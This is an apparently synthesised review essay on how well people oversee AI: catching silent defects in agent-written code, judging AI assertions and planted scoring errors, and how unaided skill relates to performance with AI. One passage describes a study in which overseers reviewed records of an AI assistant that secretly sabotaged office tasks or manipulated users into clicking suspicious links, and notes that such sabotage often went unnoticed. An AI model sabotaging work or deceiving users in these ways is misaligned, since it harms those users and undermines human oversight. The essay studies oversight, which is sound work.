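If skill at catching an AI's errors carries over to other tasks, it should at least carry over from one error to the next. Dissanayake and colleagues collected data that can test this, because each of their 36 programmers encountered two silent defects. Those who caught the first were only slightly more likely than the rest to catch the second.

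### Six functions from a coding agent

Each person used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a visible defect. The visible defect made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. People could hand in a function only after it passed the checks, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. People could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. After the first round, they saw the results for their three functions.

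The silent defects differed greatly in difficulty.

| What the function should do | Silent defect | People who resolved it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times in a room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from every class after their first | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's latest status | Keeps the first reading listed, even if a later one exists | 4 of 12 |
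| Build a queue from waiting-list requests | Keeps a member's first listed request, even if another is earlier | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capital letters | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |

Overall, people resolved 28 of 71 silent defects: 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. (One person did nothing on the last task.)

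### Where the checking broke down

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did checks beyond the required ones, yet 43 defects survived. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each case and counted where the 43 failures occurred.

| Last stage the programmer reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
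| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |

Testing the function that ignored refunds with a cancelled charge seemed sensible, but the function gave the right answer, so the test missed the defect. To expose it, a programmer had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the total was not zero. General checks, such as asking the agent to "check" the code without naming a risk, often missed such defects.

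About four fifths of the failures happened before the person had any evidence of the defect. Of the 35 cases in which someone did produce evidence, the programmer recognised the defect in 30 and resolved it in 26 of those. The hard part was thinking of the right case to try, which is close to failure anticipation because it requires an idea of where the code is likely to be wrong. Correction looks easier, but only people who had already found a defect got to attempt it, and the others might have succeeded less often. Correction may also have been easier because the functions were short and the agent could rewrite them.

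People did not check more often in the second round, but their checks led them to recognise 19 defects, compared with 11 in the first round. One participant who had failed a task in the first round said the failure suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The improvement could therefore reflect practice, better ideas about what to test, or suspicion, and the catch rate alone can't separate these explanations.

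### How well one silent defect predicted the other

Dissanayake and colleagues report that 16 people caught exactly one of the study's two silent defects. That figure and the totals for each round are enough to calculate how many people caught both and how many caught neither. The calculation below is not in their paper and covers the 35 people with a result for both defects.

| | Caught the second | Missed the second |
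|---|---|---|
| Caught the first | 6 | 4 |
| Missed the first | 12 | 13 |

Of the ten people who caught the first defect, 60 per cent caught the second. Of the 25 who missed the first, 48 per cent caught the second. The correlation between two yes-or-no results is called phi:

phi = (6 × 13 − 4 × 12) / √(10 × 25 × 18 × 17) ≈ 0.11.

If the two results had been unrelated, about five people would have caught both by chance. Six did.

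This doesn't rule out a lasting skill at finding silent defects. With 35 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for phi runs from about −0.23 to 0.43. The two defects also came from different functions. Someone who met the ignored refunds in one round and the incomplete class lists in the other would probably catch the refunds defect and miss the class lists one, however skilled she was. The feedback may have lowered phi too, because people who learned they had missed the first defect had more reason to change their approach. Since more people caught the second defect than the first, phi could not have exceeded 0.61 even if everyone who caught the first had caught the second.

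The weak correlation matters most to anyone who wants to use such tasks as a test. If the correlation between one silent defect and another is about 0.11, a test would need about 19 of them to reach a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum. People spent nearly eight minutes on each defect, so the test would take about two and a half hours, and longer if it included correct functions to measure false alarms.

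### Programming skill and experience with agents

People who rated themselves better at Python caught more silent defects. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent (a rank correlation of 0.34, p = 0.041). People who often handed work to AI agents were no better at catching the agent's mistakes than people who rarely did.

A correlation of 0.34 is surprisingly high for a score based on two defects. If we take phi at face value, the score's reliability is about 0.2, and by the reliability formula even a perfect predictor would be expected to correlate with the score at only about 0.44. So either programming skill accounts for most of whatever lasting skill the test measured, or the result is partly due to luck. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

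Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found no evidence of a similar relation in a larger group. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written *assertions*, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result and raise an error if it isn't. Each person saw up to ten assertions, some correct and some not, and could assume the function itself was right. Neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted accuracy, nor did practice at writing assertions or using language models.

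The two studies used different tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had to invent a revealing test and then repair the code, and programming skill may help more with that than with judging a single line someone else has written. Most of Kaufman and colleagues' participants also had at least moderate Python skills, which makes an effect of skill harder to detect. Both studies used self-rated proficiency, and neither included a separate programming test.

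People judged assertions poorly. They accepted 74 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, a d′ of about 0.6. For one function, which returns the elements two lists have in common, 92 per cent accepted the correct assertion and 90 per cent accepted the incorrect one. For another, over 80 per cent rejected the incorrect assertion, but about as many rejected the correct one. Participants seem to have formed an impression of each pair that had little to do with which version they saw.

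Participants also rated how completely each assertion described what the function should do. Among the correct assertions, these ratings rose slightly with the number of bugs the assertion could catch (correlation 0.18). Kaufman and colleagues conclude that programmers can tell stronger assertions from weaker ones even when they miss logical errors. The same people made both judgements, but the correlation is across judgements of assertions rather than across people, so it doesn't show whether those who judged completeness well also spotted errors.

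### After a visible failure

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people resolved the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after the visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more watchful and that a single success may undo this. The difference remained after they adjusted for function difficulty (p = 0.020), but the 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

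Another problem with the idea that a failure raises vigilance and a success lets it fade is that people resolved about 40 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible one. The rate after a success should have returned to about that level, but it fell to 9 per cent. The rate straight after a failure, 50 per cent, was not much above 40. Most of the difference between the 50 and 9 per cent rates comes from six people who did unusually badly, which fading vigilance doesn't explain.

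The engineering students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, who had experienced missed alarms in training, still checked the plant more often in a later test. Their training had included the kind of failure they later had to catch. A failed check with an explanatory comment gives people no practice at finding unflagged errors. The feedback between rounds was more like the students' training because it told people about silent defects they had missed. Success rose from 28 to 51 per cent after this feedback, but no comparison group went without it, so practice alone may explain some or all of the rise.

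### Confidence and thoroughness

If overseers knew when they had probably missed something, someone else could take a second look. Dissanayake and colleagues asked people how confident they were that each finished function met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 misses, people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the second round, confidence averaged 4.22 for silent defects that people resolved and 3.94 for those they missed. Only one person in 12 got the merged class times right, but confidence on that defect averaged 4.08, close to the overall average of 4.13.

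The procedure partly explains this, because people moved on once they were satisfied with a function and so had little reason to hand in one they doubted. Kaufman and colleagues' participants had to answer even when they were not satisfied, but their confidence was no better a guide to whether they were right. It averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both right and wrong judgements. Some assertions came with an AI-written comment that left out part of what the assertion required. Participants were more confident about these than about assertions without a comment (4.25 against 3.99), and judged them less accurately than those whose comment matched exactly.

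People's confidence in their own answers is more informative. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on AI assistants, compared people's confidence in their answers to a final test with whether the answers were right. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means that confidence carries no information, averaged 0.75 for people who had worked without AI and 0.70 for people who had used it without added support. One plausible reason for the contrast is that people often notice when they are guessing at an answer, whereas a programmer who never thinks of refunds feels no doubt about them.

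Ratings of thoroughness tracked success somewhat better. After silent-defect tasks, people rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions at 4.14 on average when they had caught the defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other also rated themselves 0.93 points higher, on average, for the task where they succeeded. But people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low. A supervisor could therefore learn something from a programmer who says she was less thorough than usual, but not from comparing her rating with a colleague's.

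The ratings came after the task, however, and finding a defect may make people feel they have been thorough. Time has the same weakness as a sign of careful checking, because finding a defect can add to it. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they recognised a silent defect and 5.8 when they missed it, but the longer time includes the repair. Kaufman and colleagues' participants had nothing to repair, and they still took longer when they correctly rejected a faulty assertion (123 seconds) than when they wrongly accepted one (97 seconds).

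Eye movements show how a comparison between people can mislead. Across all silent-defect tasks, those that people resolved had fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute than those they missed. But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed one made about seven more fixations per minute on the task they resolved. A manager who used the first result to pick careful reviewers might select people who generally make fewer fixations, without learning when they were being careful.

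### Experts who disagreed with an AI and kept their own ratings

An overseer who notices an error still has to act on it. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, measured both steps in the same people. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

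The experts agreed less with the 26 planted errors than with the AI's correct scores. The area under the ROC curve was 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen planted error gets a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score about 77 per cent of the time. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as flagging a score, the experts flagged 44 per cent of planted errors and 10 per cent of correct scores, a d′ of about 1.1. They flagged 29 per cent of the errors two points off and 55 per cent of those four points off.

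The experts seldom changed their own ratings. They revised 21 per cent of the 312 ratings where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17 per cent of the 960 where it was correct. Dong and colleagues infer that experts often recognise a bad score without changing their ratings. Leaving a rating alone can be the right response, so this may not show a gap between detecting an error and correcting it.

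Suppose a video deserves a 2 for pacing, and an expert gives it a 2 before the AI shows a planted 5. If she catches the error, she should disagree with the AI and keep her 2. She should revise only if her first rating was wrong, for example if it was a 4. The overall revision rate mixes these cases, so it can't show how often experts failed to act on what they had noticed.

The planted errors rarely misled the experts. About 17 per cent of the revisions on planted errors, or about 11 of the 312 ratings, moved towards the false score and away from the right one. The experts may have made too little use of the AI when it was right, because their first ratings were 0.87 points off on average and they were still 0.73 points off after seeing the AI's unaltered scores. That small improvement may come partly from rating the videos a second time, since no group did so without the AI.

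The experts had rated the videos first, so they could catch an error just by comparing the AI's score with their own. Detection in this experiment may therefore depend largely on how well they judged the videos unaided. Without the relevant knowledge, they could misjudge a video. In their first ratings, all 12 accepted a biology video's explanation as essentially correct, although it placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, an error the AI pointed out. The planted errors were easier in this respect because the researchers had excluded any that required knowledge from outside the video.

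Dong and colleagues pooled the experts' answers, so their results don't show whether the experts who were best at catching planted errors also gave the most accurate final ratings. Others could work this out from the individual ratings, which the researchers have released. Each expert judged 26 planted errors, far more than the two silent defects each programmer encountered, but with 12 people, even a correlation of 0.5 would have a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8.

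### Seeing an AI's two best answers

The experts had formed their own views before they saw the AI's. People who see an AI's suggestions from the start may find it much easier to accept the right ones than to reject the wrong ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had reported low confidence. One group answered without help from the researchers. Another saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

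| | Without the two answers | With the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Questions the AI got wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain of 17.4 points when the AI was right was statistically significant, but the gain of 5.3 points when it was wrong was not. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of overreliance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and only a little less often, 61 per cent of the time, when it was wrong.

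The 12-point difference between the two gains is uncertain, because the published confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 14 points. The researchers also counted the AI as wrong on a question if its most common answer in 20 attempts was wrong, but the two answers on the screen came from a separate run in which the AI could search the web, so a suggestion could still be right. People who adopted a suggestion on these questions were right 22 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those who did not.

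Xu and colleagues recruited the two groups separately. In one, 420 people answered the full set of questions unaided, and in the other, 46 people saw the two answers. The results therefore concern a way of presenting advice and don't show whether the people who accepted good suggestions were also the ones who rejected bad ones.

The unaided group also did a task closer to everyday oversight, in which they read records of an AI assistant at work and judged whether its behaviour was suspicious. Individuals were right 78 per cent of the time when the assistant was posing as a tutor and might be trying to get the user to click a suspicious link or reveal someone's email address. They were right only 44 per cent of the time when it was doing an office task and might also be secretly sabotaging something. About two thirds of the records in each collection showed real deception, so a person who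 called every record suspicious would have scored well above 44 per cent on the office tasks.

People did best at spotting manipulation and fraud they knew from everyday life. They often missed sabotage they could find only by comparing each action with the instructions, such as a wrong amount in a routine allocation. An employer who tested overseers only on the tutoring records would greatly overestimate how much sabotage they would catch. The AI's confidence could not help them catch what they missed, because on these records it was about as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

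## Correlational studies of unaided skill and performance with an AI

An employer with no good test of error detection may choose overseers who do the work well themselves. Radiologists who read X-rays best alone also read them best with an AI, but skill at ordinary chess hardly predicted who won when both players could consult a chess program.

### Radiologists with and without an AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. For each X-ray, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. For half of the readings, the radiologist also saw an AI's probabilities. The AI was about as accurate as a qualified radiologist. Most of the radiologists read different cases with and without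 the AI, but 33 read the same cases both ways, with two weeks between sessions.

A radiologist's error was the difference between the probability she gave and the average probability from five experienced chest specialists. If they averaged 95 and she said 80, her error was 15 points. The benefit of the AI was her average error without it minus her average error with it. That benefit ranged from a gain of 1.4 points to a loss of 1.3, while average errors without the AI ranged from about 6 points for the best radiologists to 14 for the worst.

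Yu and colleagues tried to predict which radiologists would benefit from an AI, using their years of experience, whether they specialised in the chest, and whether they had used AI tools before. None of these traits predicted the benefit, alone or together. When the researchers used all three to sort 136 radiologists into those who should gain more and those who should gain less, the first group gained 0.07 points and the second 0.09. The benefit did vary between radiologists. When the researchers sorted them by the benefit they actually got, with a correction for luck, one group gained 0.47 points and the other lost 0.36.

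Radiologists' error without the AI did not reliably predict how much they benefited from it either, but it strongly predicted their error with the AI. These results are compatible because if the AI helped everyone equally, the best readers would still be the best. An employer choosing people to read X-rays with this AI should therefore prefer those who read well alone. Unaided scores are of little use to a hospital deciding which of its radiologists should have the AI, and Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each person's benefit directly.

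### Why weak performers can seem to gain most

Researchers often report that an AI helps the weakest people most. Some of these findings may be due to *regression to the mean*, in which people who get an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time because part of the first score was luck.

Suppose Hana and Ivo are equally good radiologists, with a long-run average error of 10 points, and the AI reduces each one's error by one point. On the cases they read alone, Hana is unlucky and averages 12, while Ivo is lucky and averages 8. On the cases they read with the AI, their luck evens out and both average 9. Hana's error seems to have fallen by three points, and Ivo's seems to have risen by one.

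The size of the illusion depends on the reliability of the unaided scores. If skill and benefit are really unrelated, then

apparent extra benefit per point of unaided error = 1 − reliability.

With a reliability of 0.7, each extra point of unaided error would appear to add 0.3 points of benefit. Yu and colleagues found nearly the same figure, 0.31, when they measured skill and benefit on the same cases. They then measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, so that bad luck in the first set could not inflate the benefit measured in the second.

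| Radiologists' error without the AI | Benefit, measured on the same cases | Benefit, measured on separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Second lowest | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Middle | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Second highest | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Highest | 0.41 | −0.42 |

In the middle column, the AI seems to harm the best readers and help most of the others. Most of that pattern disappears in the last column. Weaker readers still tended to gain slightly more, but this relation was not statistically reliable, and the estimate for the weakest group could be off by more than 1.5 points in either direction.

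### When the AI's probability was far off

The AI's effect on radiologists varied greatly with the size of its error. When its probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When it was 20 to 40 points off, it increased their error by 1.5 points, and when it was more than 80 points off, by 17 points. The last figure is based on only 371 judgements, compared with about 176,000 for the first. Overestimates also did more harm than underestimates of the same size. The X-rays the AI misjudged may have been unusual in other ways, so the size of its error may not fully explain these differences.

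Radiologists evidently did not reliably recognise the AI's bad predictions. But these results are averages over all the radiologists, so they don't show whether bad predictions misled the best readers less. A radiologist can have a low error with the AI because she reads X-rays well and gives its predictions little weight. The study also could not measure changes over time, such as whether radiologists lose unaided skill by using the AI.

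### Chess players who consult an engine

In chess, the AI was far better than the people. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (2023), Krakowski, Luger and Raisch followed 112 players across three kinds of tournament between 2000 and 2017. In conventional chess, people play unaided. In centaur chess, they may at any time consult an engine, a program that evaluates positions and finds strong moves. In engine chess, people choose the programs and adjust their settings, and the programs play each other.

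The measure of a player's unaided skill was her Elo rating, which is calculated from past results against other rated players. The table shows how a player's chances differed when her rating was one standard deviation (183 points) higher.

| Tournament | Games analysed | Share of games drawn | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4,929 | 39% | 22 points higher | 16 points lower |
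| Centaur | 905 | 54% | No detectable change | About 2 points lower |
| Engine | 122 | 77% | No detectable change | No detectable change |

Krakowski and colleagues call the effect on losing at centaur chess negligible, but their figure of 0.01 per cent is for a single rating point. For a standard deviation, the effect is about two percentage points, still far less than 16. More games were also drawn, so results varied less between players, and 122 engine games are too few to reveal a modest effect. A further analysis, designed to distinguish the absence of an effect from a lack of evidence, favoured the view that chess skill had no material effect in either format.

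The strongest players might have stayed away from centaur chess, which would hide a relation between unaided skill and performance with an AI. This doesn't seem to have happened in 2005, the first year of these tournaments, when the average rating was 2,462 in centaur games and 2,487 in conventional ones. The gap widened later, but an analysis of only 2005 to 2008 gave similar results.

Some people were nonetheless consistently better at centaur chess than others. Krakowski and colleagues rated players on their earlier centaur games, and players rated one standard deviation higher were about 8 percentage points more likely to win a later centaur game. They also looked up the backgrounds of 12 tournament winners in the two formats that used engines. Ten had studied computing or data science. Only six had an official chess rating, and these ratings averaged 1,994, just below the usual threshold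 for an expert.

The paper goes further and describes skill with engines as unrelated to ordinary chess skill, or even negatively related to it. Its direct test of that claim compares each player's results at different times. This test can show that players whose ordinary rating rose did not also improve with engines, but it cannot show that strong players are worse with engines than weak ones. The table above is better evidence for an employer because it compares different players.

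The radiologists' skill may have mattered more than the chess players' because the radiologists were closer in ability to their AI. The chess players' ratings averaged just over 1,800 and their engines' 3,155. If the two scales were fully comparable, which they aren't quite, a player would expect to score about one point in 2,400 games against the engine. With a gap that large, the player's opinion about the best move adds little. The player can still choose the engine, adjust it and decide which positions it should examine for longer, but none of these tasks requires great skill at chess. The radiologists worked with an AI about as accurate as they were, so their own reading could still improve the result.

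### Ability alone and ability with an AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated the two abilities separately for 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without an AI. They used *item response theory*, which treats each answer as a contest between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. In its simplest form,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

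Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with the AI, and tested whether the second was needed. The estimates account for question difficulty because two people may have answered different questions. Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports that the model with two abilities scored better than the model with one on a standard measure of how well a model predicts new answers, by 50.9 with a standard error of 10.2. The two abilities are therefore not identical, but they could still be closely related, since a large enough set of answers would separate even abilities that correlate at 0.9. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people of high ability did best overall, which fits the radiologists'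 results better than the chess players'.

People of lower ability gained most from the AI, but part of such a pattern can come from measuring gains in percentage points. If an AI adds 1.5 to everyone's ability in the formula, a person who would get 50 per cent right alone rises to 82 per cent, a gain of 32 points, while a person who would get 80 per cent right alone rises to 95 per cent, a gain of 15. In the model's terms the AI has helped both equally, but the stronger person had less room to improve.

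People who were better at *theory of mind*, or working out what someone else knows and thinks, did better with the AI but not when they worked alone. Riedl gave examples to Northeastern University. Some people opened with "Help me answer this question" and never supplied the question. Others told the chatbot that they were bad at maths and needed an explanation fit for a 12-year-old. The AI gave better answers to people who thought about what information it needed. The quality of its answers to the same person also varied with how much thought they gave to this at the time.

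That within-person result makes it less likely that theory of mind is merely a proxy for general intelligence or carefulness. *Claims of emergence in AI* also reports that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero got no benefit from the AI, but the interval around that estimate, from −0.84 to 0.70, includes both a sizeable benefit and a sizeable harm. A good prompt improves the joint result by preventing errors, which doesn't show that the person would notice an error if the AI made one.

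### Whether ability with an AI is stable

Testing people's ability with an AI directly would be useful to an employer only if that ability carried over to other tasks. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* reports the nearest evidence from Riedl and Weidmann's data: how much people gained on questions the AI could solve by itself correlated at 0.80 (interval 0.53 to 0.96) with how much they gained on questions it couldn't. People who only copied the AI would gain on the first kind of question and not the second, so the correlation suggests a more general skill. However, all the questions came from one set of reasoning tasks, so the skill may not carry over to different work, such as reviewing code the AI wrote.

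The centaur players' ratings also predicted their later results, which shows stability over time at a single game.

Ability with an AI may also depend on the AI. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) had 1,258 people make advertisements with AI agents prompted to have different personalities. Conscientious people produced better text with a conscientious agent and worse text with an agreeable one. The largest effect was that extraverted people made advertisements 0.39 standard deviations worse with a conscientious agent. The experiment did not measure how well people made advertisements alone, but its results are a reason to doubt that one score can describe a person's ability with every AI.

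### Comparisons between experiments

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, also relate human skill to performance with an AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the experiments, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people working with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people working with the AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

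The benefit over people alone was largest where the AI was stronger than they were. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier meta-analysis by the same team, mostly of older kinds of AI. In that analysis, as reported in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025), the combination beat people by 0.46 standard deviations where they were stronger than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. In the newer analysis, combinations did not beat people by a wide margin where people were stronger. Regression to the mean may contribute to the newer result. If the people working alone in an experiment happen to do well, they are more likely to count as stronger than the AI, and the combination's advantage over them shrinks.

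Neither analysis can rank individuals, because a difference between groups may not hold within them. Suppose that in one experiment students answer 40 per cent of legal questions correctly alone and 60 per cent with an AI, while in another lawyers go from 80 to 82 per cent. The weaker group gains more, but the best students may gain 25 points and the worst only 15, so it would be a mistake to pick the weakest students to work with the AI. The same limit applies to *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis in which junior clinicians using an AI were less accurate than senior clinicians using one, after an adjustment for the type of scan. This result agrees with the radiology study, but it compares groups from different studies, and the difference was not reliable without the adjustment.

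Vaccaro and colleagues describe their comparisons of relative strength as exploratory. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

### A good joint score without catching errors

Performance with an AI measures more than error detection. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that a person can beat both the AI and her own unaided score by answering the questions she knows and accepting the AI's answers to the rest, which takes no skill at judging those answers.

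Suppose an AI is right on 75 per cent of questions, whatever the subject. Jonas knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and Keiko knows 60. Both accept the AI's answers to the rest. Lena also knows 40, but on the other 60 she corrects a third of the AI's errors and never rejects a right answer.

| Person | Joint score on the 100 questions | Joint score on 100 questions that none of them knows |
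|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 40 + 45 = 85 | 75 |
| Keiko | 60 + 30 = 90 | 75 |
| Lena | 40 + 45 + 5 = 90 | 83 |

Keiko does better than Jonas both alone and with the AI, so a study of people like them would find a strong correlation between unaided skill and joint performance, even though neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one outside what they already know. Keiko and Lena have the same joint score, and only the harder questions show a difference between them.

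Recchia and colleagues found signs of this strategy in data from an earlier experiment, in which people who talked to a chatbot had outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. The experimenters had credited tactics such as cross-examining the model for the higher scores. Yet on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one exchange, and a replication showed the same pattern. People may have talked longer about questions they found hard, so the pattern doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless.

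Knowing a subject helps people catch the errors that their knowledge covers. Keiko overrules the AI on 15 of its 25 mistakes and Jonas on 10. A similar effect may explain why programmers who rated their Python skills highly caught more silent defects. If so, their advantage would last only as long as they could have written the agent's work themselves.

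## Learning trials on performance with an AI and judgement without it

People can overrule an AI on questions they know the answers to, but many people now learn their subjects with an AI at hand. How well they work with the AI (*assisted performance*) may be a poor guide to how well they later do similar work without it (*retained skill*). In one randomised trial, people who had worked with a chatbot did no better on a later test without it than people who had worked without one, and in another they did worse. Retained skill helps an overseer only if she also realises that the AI is wrong, and most learning trials don't test whether people realise this.

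### Answers and hints in school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Some practised mathematics with GPT Base, an unrestricted chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4. Others practised with GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and a third group had no chatbot. The students later took an exam without any AI. According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss.

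The researchers suggest that students used GPT Base as a crutch during practice. The comparison with GPT Tutor supports this, since both groups had an AI but only the group that could get answers from it did much worse. However, GPT Tutor had several safeguards, so the trial can't show that withholding answers accounts for the whole difference. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI, even high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning.

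The exam tested the students' own mathematics, not their ability to judge a chatbot's answers. A student who can solve a problem can compare her answer with the chatbot's, so those who learned less probably had fewer ways to catch its mistakes. But they might still have noticed an absurd result, and some who could solve the problem might have accepted a wrong answer without working the problem themselves.

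*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes a narrower comparison of answers and reasons, in three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) on judging the nutrients in meals. People learned from an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. When they decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, they learned no more than from just finding out whether they were right.

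Trattner also cites *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a preprint by Shen and Tamkin (2026), as reporting a similar drawback in programming. For someone who will oversee a coding agent, debugging is the most relevant skill to test after such training. A programmer may remember what a library's functions do but be unable to find the fault in code that uses them.

### Consultants working outside their own field

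Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested management consultants on data science in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2026. They randomly assigned 986 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to use either ChatGPT, with some training in prompting it, or ordinary resources such as Google and the programming site Stack Overflow. About half finished, 260 with ChatGPT and 227 without. Each did two of three 90-minute tasks, and 44 of the firm's data scientists did the tasks without AI as a benchmark.

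| Task | Ordinary resources: points below data scientists | ChatGPT: points below data scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Write code to clean and combine data | 63 | 14 |
| Check and interpret statistical analyses | 32 | 12 |
| Build a model to predict football results | 43 | 26 |

Afterwards, without ChatGPT, everyone answered five technical questions, such as how to filter rows of data in Python or the chance of three heads in three coin tosses. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others, even on questions related to a task they had just done.

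The researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong by itself. The consultants may still have done so well at coding without correcting it, because the score counted the steps a person got right, and ChatGPT could have supplied many of these. Only five people completed every coding step correctly, and all five had ChatGPT.

Five questions are a crude test of what people learned in an afternoon, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The comparison group had also spent that time practising data science, so ChatGPT users may have learned something, but not detectably more than that group. Still, an employer who saw the 49-point gap on the coding task might expect some of it to remain without ChatGPT, and this result gives reason to doubt that.

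Unlike the mathematics exam, this trial included some judgement of AI output. In the statistics task, consultants had to find faults in an analysis plan presented as the work of an AI. Those with ChatGPT scored 20 points higher on the whole task, which also covered reading plots and calculating probabilities. However, they could ask ChatGPT to help find the faults, so their scores don't show whether they would have found them alone.

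Wiles and colleagues also tested failure anticipation by asking consultants how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems. Consultants became worse at this with experience of ChatGPT, although the researchers had expected them to improve. For all four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, including choosing the best move in noughts and crosses, consultants who had used ChatGPT put GPT-4's chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did. On two of the three problems it could solve, the groups were equally confident.

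This looks like more than a general rise in confidence, which should have raised the estimates for those two problems too. Seven problems are too few to be sure, though, and most had little to do with data science. The ChatGPT group had also been trained to use it, which may itself have made them optimistic. In the photograph experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, people became better at anticipating failures after they found out, case by case, whether the system had been right, information that three hours of successful use doesn't provide.

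Before the trial's tasks, Wiles and colleagues classed consultants as overconfident if they expected GPT-4 to solve at least four of five problems that it could not solve. These consultants gained slightly less from ChatGPT than the others, but they still gained a great deal. Consultants who were poor at predicting the AI's failures could therefore still perform well with its help, at least on tasks where ChatGPT's guidance was mostly useful.

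### Colonoscopy before and after the arrival of an AI

Students and consultants were learning something new, but experienced professionals could lose a skill they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss among 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. It was on some days and off others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

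| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

After the AI was introduced, the rate at which doctors working without it detected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If that fall reflects a loss of skill, it would also change how to interpret trials of the AI. A trial conducted after the introduction would find that the AI raised detection by about three points, even though doctors using it found adenomas no more often than they had before it was introduced.

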